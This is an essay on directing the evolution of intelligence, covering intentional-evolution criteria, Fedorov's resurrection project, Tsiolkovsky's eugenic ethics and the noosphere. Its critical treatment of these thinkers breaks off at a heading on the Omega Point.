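# Directing the evolution of intelligence: the cosmist and transhumanist case and its critics

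## What directing the evolution of intelligence means

Directing the evolution of intelligence means taking charge of the process that produced thinking beings and deciding what kinds of mind come next. Writers have defended versions of this project since the late nineteenth century. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian, wanted humanity to regulate nature and raise the dead. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected minds to converge in a final union. Transhumanists want technology to lift people past their biological limits, and some computer scientists think that artificial minds should inherit the future. Every mind known so far came out of a history that nobody planned, and all of these thinkers face the open question of whether making future minds could be a deliberate part of that history.

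*The Beginning and the End* (2013), a thesis on the meaning of life in a cosmological perspective, considers the question on the scale of the cosmos. Classical scenarios of cosmic doom assume that intelligence is insignificant and will stay so. The thesis challenges this assumption on the grounds that complexity has risen from galaxies to life, minds and technology, and considers what would follow if intelligence could have a major effect on the cosmos. But this past rise doesn't show whether anyone could direct what comes next.

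### Selection, culture and design

Brey (2008), in *Technological Design as an Evolutionary Process*, uses wolves to illustrate the three conditions natural selection needs: wolves differ in eyesight, cubs tend to take after their parents, and sharp-eyed wolves leave more cubs. Sharp sight then spreads as long as it remains an advantage in their environment. The process is blind in that neither variation nor selection depends on a goal or forecast.

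The classic evidence for this blindness comes from an experiment on bacteria that Luria and Delbrück published in 1943, which Mesoudi (2007) describes in *Foresight in cultural evolution*. They let many separate colonies breed and then exposed each one to a virus. If the virus had caused the resistant mutations, all the colonies should have shown similar levels of resistance. Instead, the levels varied in the pattern expected if the mutations had occurred at random before the exposure. Later work complicates this a little. Starving *E. coli* raise their own mutation rate, which gives them more chances of a useful mutation but does not make any given mutation more likely to be useful.

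Cultural evolution is the theory that variation, selection and inheritance also govern culture, meaning the knowledge, skills and norms that people learn from one another. Foresight can influence this process, because a learner may improve a technique before passing it on (guided variation) or compare the techniques already in use and adopt the best (content bias). Guided variation changes the technique itself. Content bias, as *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* explains, resembles natural selection because it changes only how common each technique is and needs existing variety to work on.

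Several critics conclude that culture is not Darwinian because people can foresee where their changes will lead. Mesoudi answers that these critics mistake the ability to plan ahead for the ability to predict accurately. For example, Thomas Edison intended his 1877 phonograph for office dictation and opposed its use for music. Mesoudi concedes that a researcher can pick such stories to suit a thesis. The evidence also does not support the view that cultural variation is blind. *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021) rejects both that view and the claim that directed variation defeats evolutionary theory.

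To design something is to make it for a purpose already in mind. Brey compares the designer to an animal breeder, since both try to produce certain traits and neither fully controls the result. The designer has even less control once the product reaches the market, where buyers, regulators and accidents determine whether more of it is made. Brey therefore allows two kinds of explanation. A pan has a curved handle because its designer wanted an easy grip, but variation and selection may be needed to explain how pans changed over several centuries. Each step in a long history can therefore be deliberate without anyone having planned the whole.

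### Three tests of intentional evolution

John Stewart, who popularised the phrase "intentional evolution", relies on the same distinction. Stewart (2008), in *The Evolutionary Manifesto*, grants that people have always invented things on purpose, but denies that they have so far been trying to advance evolution. A workable definition should respect that difference. Intentional evolution is change in living or thinking beings, over many generations, that agents bring about while meeting three tests:

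- they foresee the long-run outcome, at least in outline;
- they act in order to bring it about;
- they can correct course when things go wrong.

These tests exclude much of what people loosely call humanity directing evolution. The biologist Julian Huxley compared humanity to a newly appointed managing director of evolution, but he also held, in his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, that man determines the future course of evolution "whether he is conscious of what he is doing or not". Unconscious effects are influence rather than direction. Beavers also have this kind of influence, because their dams change the conditions under which later beavers live and breed.

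Directing evolution also requires looking far enough ahead. *Choosing Fitness-Enhancing Innovations Can Be Detrimental under Fluctuating Environments* is about animals that can predict the effects of their behaviour and choose what suits them now. According to the title, such choices can do harm when conditions keep changing.

Antibiotic resistance clearly fails the tests, even though people foresaw it. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that doses too small to kill microbes could make them resistant. Doctors and farmers have since changed bacteria over a vast number of generations, knowing roughly what would happen but not aiming for it. They can only partly correct the change, because restricting a drug does not reliably remove resistance that has already spread.

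Modern wheat breeding shows that intentional evolution is possible. The first farmers probably changed wheat without meaning to, by sowing grain that had stayed on the ear until harvest. Twentieth-century breeders deliberately crossed tall wheats with dwarf Japanese stock to get short, stiff stalks that would hold up a heavy ear. They discarded the crosses that failed and resumed breeding whenever a new strain of rust fungus overcame the plants' resistance. However, their forecasts covered decades rather than ages, and they were working on a species other than their own.

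A national eugenics programme has the aim without the foresight. The German sterilisation law of 1933, under which doctors sterilised some 400,000 people, was supposed to remove hereditary illness from the population. Consider a recessive condition, one that appears only in people who carry two copies of a gene variant. Let *q* be the variant's share of all copies of that gene. With random mating, the affected proportion of the population is *q*². If no affected person ever has children, then after *n* generations the variant's share has fallen to

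*q* / (1 + *nq*).

For a recessive condition that affects one person in 10,000, the gene's frequency, *q*, is 0.01, and halving it takes 100 generations, or about 2,500 years, because 99 per cent of the copies are in healthy carriers, whom the programme does not sterilise. The geneticist R. C. Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917. A dominant condition would decline much faster, but "feeble-mindedness", the diagnosis such programmes relied on most, was not a single-gene trait. Mistakes would also have been hard to correct, because sterilisation was generally irreversible for the person who underwent it, and its effect on the population would have become visible only long after the officials responsible were dead.

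The design of an artificial mind is harder to classify. A single system is a product rather than a lineage, so the question arises only when each generation of systems helps to shape the next. Engineers choose the structure, the training data and the measure of success, and a training procedure then adjusts the system's internal numbers until it scores well. Because they do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, they are close to Brey's breeder. They plainly act on purpose, but it is doubtful that they foresee the long-run outcome, since a forecast of how the next system will perform is little help in predicting its tenth descendant. Whether they can correct the outcome depends on whether people keep the power to retrain or withdraw a system after copies are in wide use. An artificial lineage could therefore pass all three tests or only the test of purpose, depending on how people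 manage it.

The idea of directing evolution may fail under any definition of evolution. *Anticipating the ultimate innovation, volitional evolution* (2015) makes this objection, using "volitional evolution", the biologist E. O. Wilson's term for much the same thing. If evolution means any change in how common a gene variant is, the idea is trivial, because two musicians who marry and have children in an unmusical town may already be directing it. If it means the origin of a new species, someone would ordinarily have to isolate a population and wait for new traits to become universal in it. If it means change in general, the word loses its scientific content. The article adds that human standards of health, beauty and intelligence are themselves products of past evolution, so anyone who applied them would still be under its direction.

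The argument about standards proves too much, because it would also rule out deliberate wheat breeding. A wheat breeder's liking for bread has an evolutionary history too, but the breeder still decides which plants to cross. The crossing is deliberate because of what the breeder foresees, wants and can undo, wherever the wants came from. The definition requires change over many generations but not a new species, and the tests exclude the musicians.

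The article's more serious point is that people who set out to create a new kind of human do not evolve but impose the change on their descendants. To keep the programme going, they would have to design those descendants to continue it and never reverse it, and descendants so limited would no longer be directing anything. Under the three tests, each generation must therefore also inherit the power to correct the plan, because a plan that only its founders could revise would be intentional for only one generation.

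### Direction, control and value

Advocates usually present the case for directing evolution as a single argument. In the opening pages of the manifesto, Stewart asserts that evolution has a trajectory, that on Earth it will stall unless humans drive it consciously, and that those who understand this should commit themselves to advancing it. This argument combines three claims. The *trajectory claim* is that evolution tends towards greater complexity, cooperation or intelligence. The *control claim* is that intelligent beings can steer their own further evolution over the long run. The *value claim* is that they have good reason to do so, and to steer it towards more intelligence.

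People can direct evolution towards an outcome it shows no tendency to reach. Wheat has no tendency to grow shorter, because a short plant among tall ones loses the competition for light, but breeders made it shorter anyway. Knowing where evolution is heading also doesn't guarantee control over it. Resistant bacteria predictably gain ground wherever people use an antibiotic heavily, and hospitals that know this still have trouble preventing it. A strong trend may even make control harder. Stewart holds that the advantages of cooperation will push life towards larger cooperative groups whether the search for improvements works by genetic trial and error, culture or conscious intent. If that is right, the trend helps people who want larger cooperative groups, but leaves people who want a different outcome less room to choose one.

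The value claim is also independent, since someone could accept that life tends towards ever larger and cleverer organisations, and that humans could speed this up, yet see no reason to do so. Conversely, Powell and Buchanan (2011), in *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, defend deliberate genetic change on grounds that someone who thinks evolution has no direction could accept. They argue that constraints on unguided evolution severely limit its ability to deliver what people rightly value, including survival, and that it destroys life wantonly and often causes suffering on a massive scale. They think deliberate modification could do better, provided that people develop rules of caution for it.

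The value claim depends on the control claim in one respect, because reasons to steer evolution presuppose some ability to steer it. If the control claim is false, a person may still have reason to wish for more intelligence in the universe, but no reason to try to produce it. The value claim also has two halves, and some of its supporters hold only one. Huxley wanted people to direct evolution towards the fullest realisation of human possibilities, in which he valued enjoyment, artistic creation and spiritual experience as well as intelligence.

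### Restoration, continuation and succession

People who accept all three claims can still disagree about whom the steering is for. Fedorov and his followers want to bring back people who have died (*restoration*). Huxley and most later transhumanists want to transform existing people and their descendants (*continuation*). Others, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, defend replacing humans with new minds (*succession*).

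The border between continuation and succession is blurry. Huxley defined transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", yet he expected an existence as different from today's as today's is from that of Peking man, a form of *Homo erectus*. *Anticipating the ultimate innovation* offers a possible criterion for continuation in individuals: the later being must retain enough of the earlier one that it could, in theory, change back. This works less well for lineages. No living human could turn back into *Homo erectus*, but most people would still say that humans descended from it, and would hesitate to say that a machine that took humanity's place had descended from humans.

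### From Fedorov to the present

Fedorov died in 1903, and his followers published his main work, *The Philosophy of the Common Task*, in two volumes in 1906 and 1913. The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who had studied as a young man in the library where Fedorov worked, published his first major paper on space travel in 1903. In Paris in the 1920s, Teilhard, the philosopher Édouard Le Roy and the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky introduced the word "noosphere" for the layer of thought around the Earth. The Church refused Teilhard permission to publish his best-known book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, so it came out only in 1955, after his death.

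In Britain, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane wrote *Daedalus* (1923), about using science to remake human biology, and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal wrote *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), about space colonies and altered bodies. Huxley's 1957 essay made the word "transhumanism" widely known, though the Canadian philosopher W. D. Lighthall had used it in 1940. Huxley also wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's book. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design better machines than itself, and Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) presented such machines as humanity's offspring.

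Organised transhumanism dates from about the same time. The philosopher Max More set out its principles in 1990, and Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Stewart published *Evolution's Arrow* in 2000 and the manifesto in 2008. He has also written *Human Superintelligence*, a guide to becoming superintelligent. *The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (Vidal, 2009) includes a chapter by Stewart, two critical commentaries on it and his reply, alongside papers on physics and biology. In his 2023 talk "AI Succession", Sutton urged people to prepare for artificial minds to take over from them.

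## Russian cosmism and the duty to regulate nature

Fedorov's idea of controlling nature came from Orthodox Christianity rather than biology. He published very little during his twenty-five years at Moscow's Rumiantsev Museum. Leo Tolstoy, who knew him, wrote to a friend that Fedorov's plan for the bodily resurrection of all humans was "not as crazy as it sounds", but added that he had never shared such views. The letter appears at the front of Fedorov's *What was man created for?* (1990), the main English selection of his writings.

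Later writers called Fedorov the founder of Russian cosmism, a label for Russian thinkers who gave humanity an active role in the cosmos. Mikhail Epstein's *Cosmism* (2021), an entry in Filosofia, an online encyclopedia of Russian thought, defines it as a philosophy of "active evolutionism", according to which the human mind can and must regulate and transform the laws of nature. Fedorov held this view, but with the unusual aim of controlling nature for the sake of people who were already dead.

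### Fedorov's argument

Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, trace Fedorov's thought to the great droughts and famines of 1876–1880 and 1889–1891, which colonial rule and capitalist trade made far deadlier. He did not set out his reasoning in numbered steps, but it has four premises:

1. Death comes from a blind natural force, and serves no purpose that people ought to respect.
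2. Human reason can learn to regulate that force.
3. The living owe their lives to people who have died.
4. Only life can repay a debt of life.

He concluded that humanity has one common task, which is to raise all of the dead.

On the first premise, famine, disease and old age are all effects of a single enemy. This also explains why Fedorov thought socialism too narrow. Socialists wanted to end the division between rich and poor, but he thought poverty would last as long as death did, and that the division between the living and the dead was the deeper injustice.

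The second premise is a version of the control claim. The encyclopedia article *Fëdorov, Nikolai Fëdorovich (1829–1903)* quotes Fedorov's view that nature begins in human beings "not only to be conscious of itself but also to control itself". His favourite practical example was the weather. In 1891, a year of famine in Russia, Robert Dyrenforth set off explosives in Texas to try to make rain, with funding from the US Congress. He never showed that the explosions caused any. Fedorov read about such experiments and proposed that the world's armies take up the work. Conscription already gave governments disciplined young men and explosives in every district, so the same soldiers could fight drought instead of one another.

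Even complete success in regulating the weather would not show that the dead can be raised, because regulating a force controls only what it does from now on, and resurrection requires undoing what it has already done. Similarly, a cure for every disease would not help a patient who had already died. Dobieszewski suggests, probably rightly, that Fedorov would have welcomed research into whether stem cells could repair ageing bodies, but that research supports the second premise only for people who are still alive.

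The third and fourth premises are moral. Epstein describes the duty as one of returning a gift, in which sons who received life from their fathers give it back. Fedorov denied that people can do this by raising children of their own, because a child replaces a dead grandfather without doing anything for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)*, by Charles Tandy and R. Michael Perry, explains that someone else can take the place of a citizen or a comrade but not of a person one loves, and that a memory of that person is not the person. If that is right, neither descendants nor monuments can fulfil the duty. It still doesn't follow that the duty exists, and gratitude for a gift nobody asked for is weaker ground for a universal obligation than Fedorov needed.

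### Raising the dead by labour

Fedorov thought that people had to raise the dead themselves, following Christ's example, whereas most Christians wait for God to do it at the end of time. Russian has a word for each idea, though English translates both as "resurrection". Medzibrodszky, in a thesis on Fedorov, renders *voskresenie* as passive resurrection and *voskreshenie* as active resurrection, which is roughly the difference between rising from the dead and raising them. Fedorov treated the Last Judgement as a warning of what would happen if people refused to take part. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he believed literally that a resurrection without human participation would save only the elect and leave everyone else to eternal punishment, but that everyone would be saved if people united in the common task.

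Fedorov extended the idea from the dead to everything else, often repeating that people must turn whatever is given (*darovoe*) into something made by labour (*trudovoe*). Birth is given, since parents do not design a child or understand how it grows. Children who resurrected their parents would be doing so by labour, because they would have to know how to build a body. The living would also remake their own bodies, adding organs and learning to nourish themselves without killing other creatures.

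Fedorov wanted to rebuild public life around this work. He thought modern towns had cut people off from those they owed most by moving graveyards to the outskirts. He proposed to put the cemetery back at the centre of each settlement and to gather the school, the museum, the cathedral and the observatory around it. Epstein describes the museum as a laboratory of resurrection, where archived knowledge would be used to re-create the people it concerned. Fedorov thought the division between the learned and the unlearned was worse than that between rich and poor, because the learned had the knowledge the task required but treated it as an end in itself. He wanted scholars to lose their separate status and serve as a temporary task force.

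Fedorov was among the first people to propose settling space for a practical reason, which was to house the resurrected. The Earth has more room for them than he supposed. The Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. Spread over the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land, they would have some 1,270 square metres each, which would make the planet as a whole less crowded than Bangladesh is now. The number would also stop growing, because Fedorov expected procreation to cease once death did. Ice, desert and the food supply would be harder problems than the amount of land. Fedorov also wanted people to leave the Earth because he believed that the universe itself would run down and die unless rational beings took charge of it.

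### Progress at the expense of the dead

Natural selection would stop in a world without births or deaths, and bodies could change only if people chose to change them. Fedorov therefore wanted to end Darwinian evolution, and he attacked the belief in progress because he saw the same process in it. Chepurin and Dubilet quote his complaint that people who equate progress with development apply an idea taken from blind nature to human life. In nature, each generation pushes out the one before. Believers in progress approve of the same thing in history and judge their ancestors inferior. Fedorov called this attitude "generational egoism" and progress itself "true hell".

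This makes Fedorov an awkward intellectual ancestor for anyone who wants humanity to have successors. He wanted to bring back past generations. By his standard, artificial minds that took humanity's place would wrong it as the young usually wrong the old, by displacing them, but this time no one would be left to repair the wrong. Their superior intelligence would not excuse them, since every generation that believes in progress thinks itself superior to the last. He might have tolerated successors only if they brought back the people they had replaced.

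Fedorov's objection applies to the value claim generally. Many advocates of directed evolution accept past suffering as necessary for a better future. Fedorov replied that the people who suffered did not receive the benefit, and that a benefit to someone else does not compensate them. One can accept this without believing in resurrection. If the dead cannot be brought back, their loss is permanent, and anyone who plans to sacrifice living people for later ones has to justify it to the people sacrificed.

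### Lost information and personal identity

Fedorov expected scientists to collect the scattered particles of the dead and put them back together. But a person's particles are poor evidence of who that person was. A body exchanges most of its atoms during life, and after death they pass through soil, plants and animals into other people, so the same carbon atom may have belonged to two ancestors. People are distinguished largely by the arrangement of matter in their brains, which begins to break down within minutes of death. Most people who ever lived also left no writing, portrait or identifiable bone to help reconstruct them.

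Svetlana Semenova (1941–2014), who did more than anyone to revive interest in Fedorov in the late Soviet Union, offered several ways round this difficulty, which Epstein describes in Filosofia's *Semenova, Svetlana*. She cited Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, who thought that the soul stays with each particle of the body after the body disintegrates. That would keep the particles identifiable, but no laboratory could use a doctrine about souls, and Epstein notes that it hardly fits a project in which the children of the dead resurrect them. Semenova also considered cloning from a single cell. A clone would share the dead person's genes, as an identical twin does, but not their memories.

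She took her most ambitious suggestion from Aleksei Maneev, a Belarusian physicist, who proposed that a dying body gives off a "biological field" that preserves all the information about the body, much as radio waves keep travelling after the transmitter stops. No accepted experiment has detected such a field. The comparison with radio also counts against the plan, because a signal that left someone who died in 1826 would now be two hundred light years away, and nothing can travel fast enough to catch up with it.

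Fedorov's texts contain an answer to the charge of impossibility. He said that ideas are neither subjective nor objective but "projective", meaning that they are plans for changing what exists, so the fact that something doesn't exist yet can't refute them. Semenova added that photography, sound recording and computing had already brought resurrection closer, although their inventors didn't intend this. This is a fair reply to someone who dismisses the project because no one knows how to begin. It justifies research and careful archives, but not reorganising the whole of society around a result that may be physically unobtainable, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.

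If the information did survive, a laboratory could use it twice and produce two people who each remember the same childhood. They could not both be the man who died, and neither would have a better claim to be him. Fedorov's attachment to the original particles rules out duplicates, because the same atoms cannot be in two places, but it brings back the problem of shared carbon. Semenova's willingness to work from information alone avoids that problem but makes duplicates possible again.

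The improved bodies also raise a question about identity. When critics accused Fedorov of wanting to raise corpses, Semenova answered that the resurrected would have perfected bodies, live on sunlight and air, and alter their organs at will. A peasant woman who died at eighty, confused and half blind, would presumably not want to return in that condition. But the more her descendants improve her, the less clear it is that they have brought her back.

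### The consent of the dead and the labour of the living

The dead cannot consent to being resurrected. Fedorov could reply that nobody consents to being born either, and that a resurrected person can at least give an opinion. This reply would be stronger if the person could then refuse the new life. Fedorov regarded death as a sign of humanity's immaturity, and his plans make no provision for someone who would rather have stayed dead. Even if the living owe resurrection to the dead as a debt, the resurrected should be free to decline it, just as a creditor may decline repayment.

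His theology gives him a stronger reply. If most of the dead face eternal punishment unless the living raise them first, then resurrecting them without permission resembles rescuing an unconscious swimmer. The reply works only if the danger is real. A reader who does not believe in eternal punishment must treat the dead as people whose wishes are mostly unknown.

The living, however, can object to the work. Stepanova argues that Fedorov replaces the individual personality in history with an average category, "the son of men", and relies on labour where others would look to freedom and creativity. Epstein makes a similar objection on liberal grounds. A liberal protects each person's right to choose her own purposes, and so has to reject a common task that everyone must serve in something like a labour army. Epstein fears that such a regime could go beyond the Soviet accusation that someone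 was an enemy of the people and call him an enemy of the universe.

Fedorov saw himself as an opponent of coercion. Chepurin and Dubilet quote his remark that one cannot call a society adult if it "cannot make do without surveillance, coercion, and punishment". He expected people to take part once education had shown them their duty. But he also relied on conscript armies and wanted the Russian tsar to lead the work. He said little about what would happen to those who were educated and still unwilling, though his project needed everyone and so could not easily exempt them.

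Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to the control of life that modern states exercise. The French philosopher Michel Foucault called it *biopolitics* when a state treats the life of its population as something to protect, measure and improve. He thought that such states also decide whose lives are not worth protecting. In a 2016 book on Stalinism, the political theorist Sergei Prozorov counts Fedorov as a radical biopolitical thinker who wanted to transform life, not merely regulate it, and treats him as a partial forerunner of Stalin's attempt to remake Soviet society.

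Chepurin and Dubilet reply that Fedorov fundamentally opposed biopolitics, because he gave the dead the priority that a biopolitical state gives the living. He also refused to abandon anyone who had ever lived, whereas such a state lets some people flourish at the expense of others. They add that his view of nature was more complex than hostility. He rejected the nineteenth-century picture of nature as a struggle for survival and described the common task as a natural one that had not yet begun.

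They are right about whom the project is for, and right that universal resurrection has little in common with Stalin's purges. But Prozorov's charge still holds in another form. Placing the dead first leaves power over the living intact and gives it a purpose the living may not revise, because the dead, to whom they owe their labour, cannot release them from the debt. Fedorov also expected procreation to end, and hardly any state has tried to control reproduction so completely.

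### The Biocosmists and Tsiolkovsky

A small group of anarchist poets in Moscow and Petrograd, who called themselves Biocosmists, turned the common task from a duty into a right. In the early 1920s, Alexander Svyatogor and the others declared that every person had a right to exist for ever and to move freely through cosmic space. They also demanded resurrection and rejuvenation, but dropped Fedorov's Christianity. Calling the task a right answers the objection about compulsory labour, since people may decline to use a right. But it also removes Fedorov's reason for starting with the dead, because they cannot claim a right. The group lasted only a few years.

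Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935) had a far longer influence. He worked out the basic equation of rocket flight, and the Soviet state honoured him as the father of its space programme while suppressing much of his philosophy. Epstein says that Tsiolkovsky regarded himself as Fedorov's disciple. But while Fedorov saw death as an evil to reverse, Tsiolkovsky thought that the things that really matter do not die.

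Atoms are what matter in Tsiolkovsky's system. In essays such as *The Monism of the Universe* (1925), he held that every atom can feel. An atom feels almost nothing in a stone, a little in a simple animal and a great deal in a brain. An organism is a temporary association of atoms, and when it dies they join others. An atom does not notice the ages it spends in dead matter, so it experiences one life as following immediately on another. Over an unlimited time it will pass through every kind of life in the universe.

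Tsiolkovsky based his ethics on the belief that atoms can feel. Since a person's atoms will later belong to other creatures, he reasoned, their misery will become that person's own, so even a perfectly selfish being has reason to eliminate it. He thought that advanced civilisations on other worlds had already done so. In his view, it was kinder for them to settle a planet with their own happy descendants than to let life there evolve through millions of years of pain. Where they found imperfect life, they would end it without suffering, much as a gardener clears weeds. A few planets, including Earth, evolved unaided as an occasional source of new forms. On Earth, he wanted society to encourage the most gifted people to have children and to prevent those he considered defective from having any. Eugenists in the West supported the same policy without relying on a belief in sentient atoms.

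Each step leads to the next, as a small calculation shows. Since unfelt time counts for nothing, an atom's fortune depends on the average quality of the time it spends in living things. Give perfect happiness the value 1 and misery the value −1. An atom that spends nine years in perfect lives for every year in a miserable one has an average of

(9 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 10 = 0.8.

If someone eliminates the miserable creatures, the atom spends that tenth year in dead matter without experiencing it, so its average rises to 1. If the creatures are instead fairly happy, with a value of 0.5, the average with them is 0.95, and eliminating them still raises it to 1. Tsiolkovsky presented the elimination of imperfect life as a way to prevent suffering, but his premises also imply that creatures that are glad to be alive should be eliminated just because others are happier.

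No observation supports Tsiolkovsky's premise that atoms feel, and he never explained how billions of separate feelings would add up to one person's experience. But rejecting this premise does not remove the danger. Someone who doesn't believe atoms feel may still hold that only the universe's average happiness has value, and will reach the same conclusion about a contented but imperfect animal. The danger comes from the premise that a living creature matters only as a place where good or bad feeling occurs. If we reject that, Tsiolkovsky's gardener wrongs the creature he kills, even if every atom in its body goes on to a better life.

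Fedorov had already rejected that premise when he insisted that nobody can replace a loved one. This disagreement therefore outweighs the two men's shared enthusiasm for space. Fedorov wanted to settle the planets to make room for everyone who had ever lived, while Tsiolkovsky wanted to rid them of beings he considered imperfect.

### An invented tradition?

The distance between them lends some support to the German historian Michael Hagemeister, who argues in *Russian Cosmism in the 1920s and Today* (1997) and later essays that "Russian cosmism" is an invented tradition. The thinkers it covers did not use the name or see themselves as one school. Soviet writers began to group them together in the 1970s, and their successors presented cosmism as a uniquely Russian achievement, playing down how much some of it owed to Western science and to occult movements such as Theosophy.

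Much of Epstein's account supports him, although Epstein treats cosmism as a genuine tradition. Epstein says it emerged as a trend in the discussions of the 1970s and 1980s, but he traces its origins to the *Dove Book*, a collection of folk verses from around 1500 in which human thoughts come from the clouds and human bodies from damp earth. A label that covers these verses as well as Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and the geochemist Vernadsky can't refer to a very definite doctrine. Epstein's account of the Lenin mausoleum raises a similar doubt. He says that its designers meant to preserve the body until new technology could resurrect it. Leonid Krasin, who worked on the preservation, had predicted in 1921 that science would one day bring back great historical figures. But officials at first kept the body only so that mourners could see it, and a plan to revive great men is much narrower than a duty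 to raise everyone.

Defenders of the tradition can answer that historians often name a movement after its members are dead, and that Kierkegaard is relevant to existentialism even though he never heard of it. They can argue that the grouping depends on whether ideas passed from one person to another, and some did. Fedorov's pupils edited his papers. In the 1920s Alexander Gorsky, Nikolai Setnitsky and Valerian Muravyov developed his project, and Semenova later drew on Gorsky's work. George Young's history *The Russian Cosmists* (2012) defends the grouping as a loose family of thinkers with related themes. *Русский космизм в идеях и лицах* ("Russian Cosmism in Ideas and Faces", 2019), by Semenova's daughter Anastasia Gacheva, goes further and presents cosmism as an original current of Russian philosophy and science.

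Semenova looked for the unity in a shared thesis. She and Gacheva argued in a 1993 anthology that "active evolution" would be a more exact name than cosmism. They meant a new stage in which humanity takes "the steering wheel of evolution in its own hands" and directs it by reason and moral sense. On this view, humans are an interim kind of being who must change their own nature as well as the world around them. The thesis is clear enough to unite several of the cosmists, but it isn't distinctively Russian. Huxley accepted a very similar one, and Semenova also found it in Teilhard and the Indian philosopher Sri Aurobindo.

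Hagemeister's charge therefore holds against the broad tradition but not against the narrower line from Fedorov through his followers to Semenova. Neither finding refutes any of Fedorov's premises. But because later editors selected the cosmists for their agreement, that agreement should not count as independent support for their views.

The label also has political uses. Epstein observes that Semenova's later writings became increasingly hostile to liberalism and the West, which she associated with pleasure-seeking and consumption. The French political scientist Juliette Faure describes how members of the Izborsk Club, a nationalist think tank that the novelist Alexander Prokhanov founded in 2012, promote cosmism as a Russian answer to transhumanism. They present it as a spiritual and collective alternative to Western materialism and individualism, and they use it to support state-led technological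 development. Gacheva's book came out in a popular science series of the Russian Foundation for Basic Research, a state fund, so interest in cosmism extends beyond nationalist circles.

Readers on the left have claimed Fedorov too. Chepurin and Dubilet find in him an exceptionally broad communism that includes the dead, and they stress his attacks on colonial trade and the expulsion of peasants from their land. The nationalists can cite his hopes for the tsar and for Russia's leadership of humanity, but they have more trouble with the common task, because Russia was supposed to help resurrect everyone's ancestors, including those of its enemies.

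## The noosphere and the Omega Point

Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945), a geochemist whom later editors grouped with Fedorov as a cosmist, studied how living things move chemical elements around the Earth. He used the term "noosphere", from the Greek words for mind and sphere, to mean a change in the state of the planet that a chemist could measure. Teilhard's noosphere, which readers often treat as the same idea, was a stage in a cosmic story that begins with a trace of consciousness in every particle of matter and ends in union with God.

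### One word, two concepts

The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess coined the older word, "biosphere", in 1875. Vernadsky lectured on geochemistry at the Sorbonne in 1922–23, and Teilhard and Le Roy knew of these lectures, according to the English edition of Vernadsky's *The Biosphere* (1926). Teilhard used the word "noosphere" in an essay at about the same time but did not publish the essay. Le Roy used the word in lectures at the Collège de France, which he published in 1927, and said that he and Teilhard had reached the idea together. Vernadsky credits both men in *The Biosphere and the Noosphere* (1945), which came out in the month he died.

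Vernadsky and Teilhard defined even the older term, "biosphere", differently. For Vernadsky, it is the whole region where life exists: the lower atmosphere, the oceans and the top three kilometres or so of the continents. By his estimate, living things make up only about 0.25 per cent of its weight. Teilhard explained in a note to a 1947 essay that he used the word for the living layer alone. Vernadsky's noosphere is therefore a new state of the same rocks, air and water, which begins when human thought and labour rearrange them on a large scale, while Teilhard's is an additional layer of thought, "outside and above the biosphere". In *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*, a line-by-line commentary on the essay, Vidal (2021) notes that Vernadsky's version was secular and materialist, so a reader can accept it without Teilhard's theology.

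Vernadsky noted that industry was making iron and aluminium in bulk, although metallic iron is rare in nature and he believed that metallic aluminium had never existed on Earth before. He was struck by how few human bodies it took to do this. He repeated a calculation by the economist Lujo Brentano that everyone alive, standing on a square metre each, would take up less room than Lake Constance. The calculation is wrong, because the 2.3 billion or so people alive in 1943 would have needed about 2,300 square kilometres, and the lake covers about 540. But that is only 0.0015 per cent of the Earth's land, so Vernadsky's conclusion holds. *Global Human-Made Mass Exceeds All Living Biomass* (2020), by Emily Elhacham and colleagues, also supports him. It estimates that buildings, roads and other manufactured things had come to weigh about as much as all life on Earth, not counting the water in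 living things.

It puzzled Vernadsky that thought can change material processes even though it is not a form of energy. Much of the puzzle disappears if thinking is something brains do. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but it can move a finger to flip a switch and so control the much larger amount of energy that a power station supplies. This explains how a small mass of people can alter a planet without any special mental force, though it does not explain why brain activity involves experience.

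The end of the essay goes beyond earth science. Vernadsky wrote it in the middle of the Second World War, and told readers they could face the future with confidence because democratic ideals agreed with the laws of nature. He counted the unity and equality of all humans as one of these laws and said that nobody could oppose this law with impunity. Yet he defined a law of nature as a precisely established generalisation from experience, and nobody can oppose a law of that kind. If an army can oppose human equality, then equality is a moral principle, and nothing in geology guarantees that it will win.

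Vernadsky also conceded that people were changing the biosphere consciously "and even more so, unconsciously". A noosphere in his sense can therefore exist while nobody controls it. The astrophysicist Adam Frank and the astrobiologists David Grinspoon and Sara Walker distinguish uncontrolled from self-regulating technology in *Intelligence as a Planetary Scale Process* (2022). They define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that operates at the scale of a planet and forms part of how its systems work. They divide a planet's history into four stages. In the first, life has little effect on the planet, and in the second it helps to keep the planet habitable. In the third, where they place the present Earth, technology disrupts the planet without regulating its own effects. In the fourth, technology may come to sustain the conditions it depends on. The second stage owes much to Gaia,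 the chemist James Lovelock's idea of a self-regulating Earth, which *Vernadsky's Biosphere, Teilhard's Noosphere, and Lovelock's Gaia* describes as nature-centred, in contrast to the human-centred noosphere.

The response to ozone depletion shows what the fourth stage would require. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and a United Nations assessment in 2022 expected the layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066. People foresaw an effect on the whole planet, acted on the forecast and checked the result. They have known for even longer that carbon dioxide warms the Earth, but its concentration is still rising. Even complete success with both problems would give people control of the air but not of future minds, and Teilhard's noosphere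 is supposed to include minds.

### From matter to Omega

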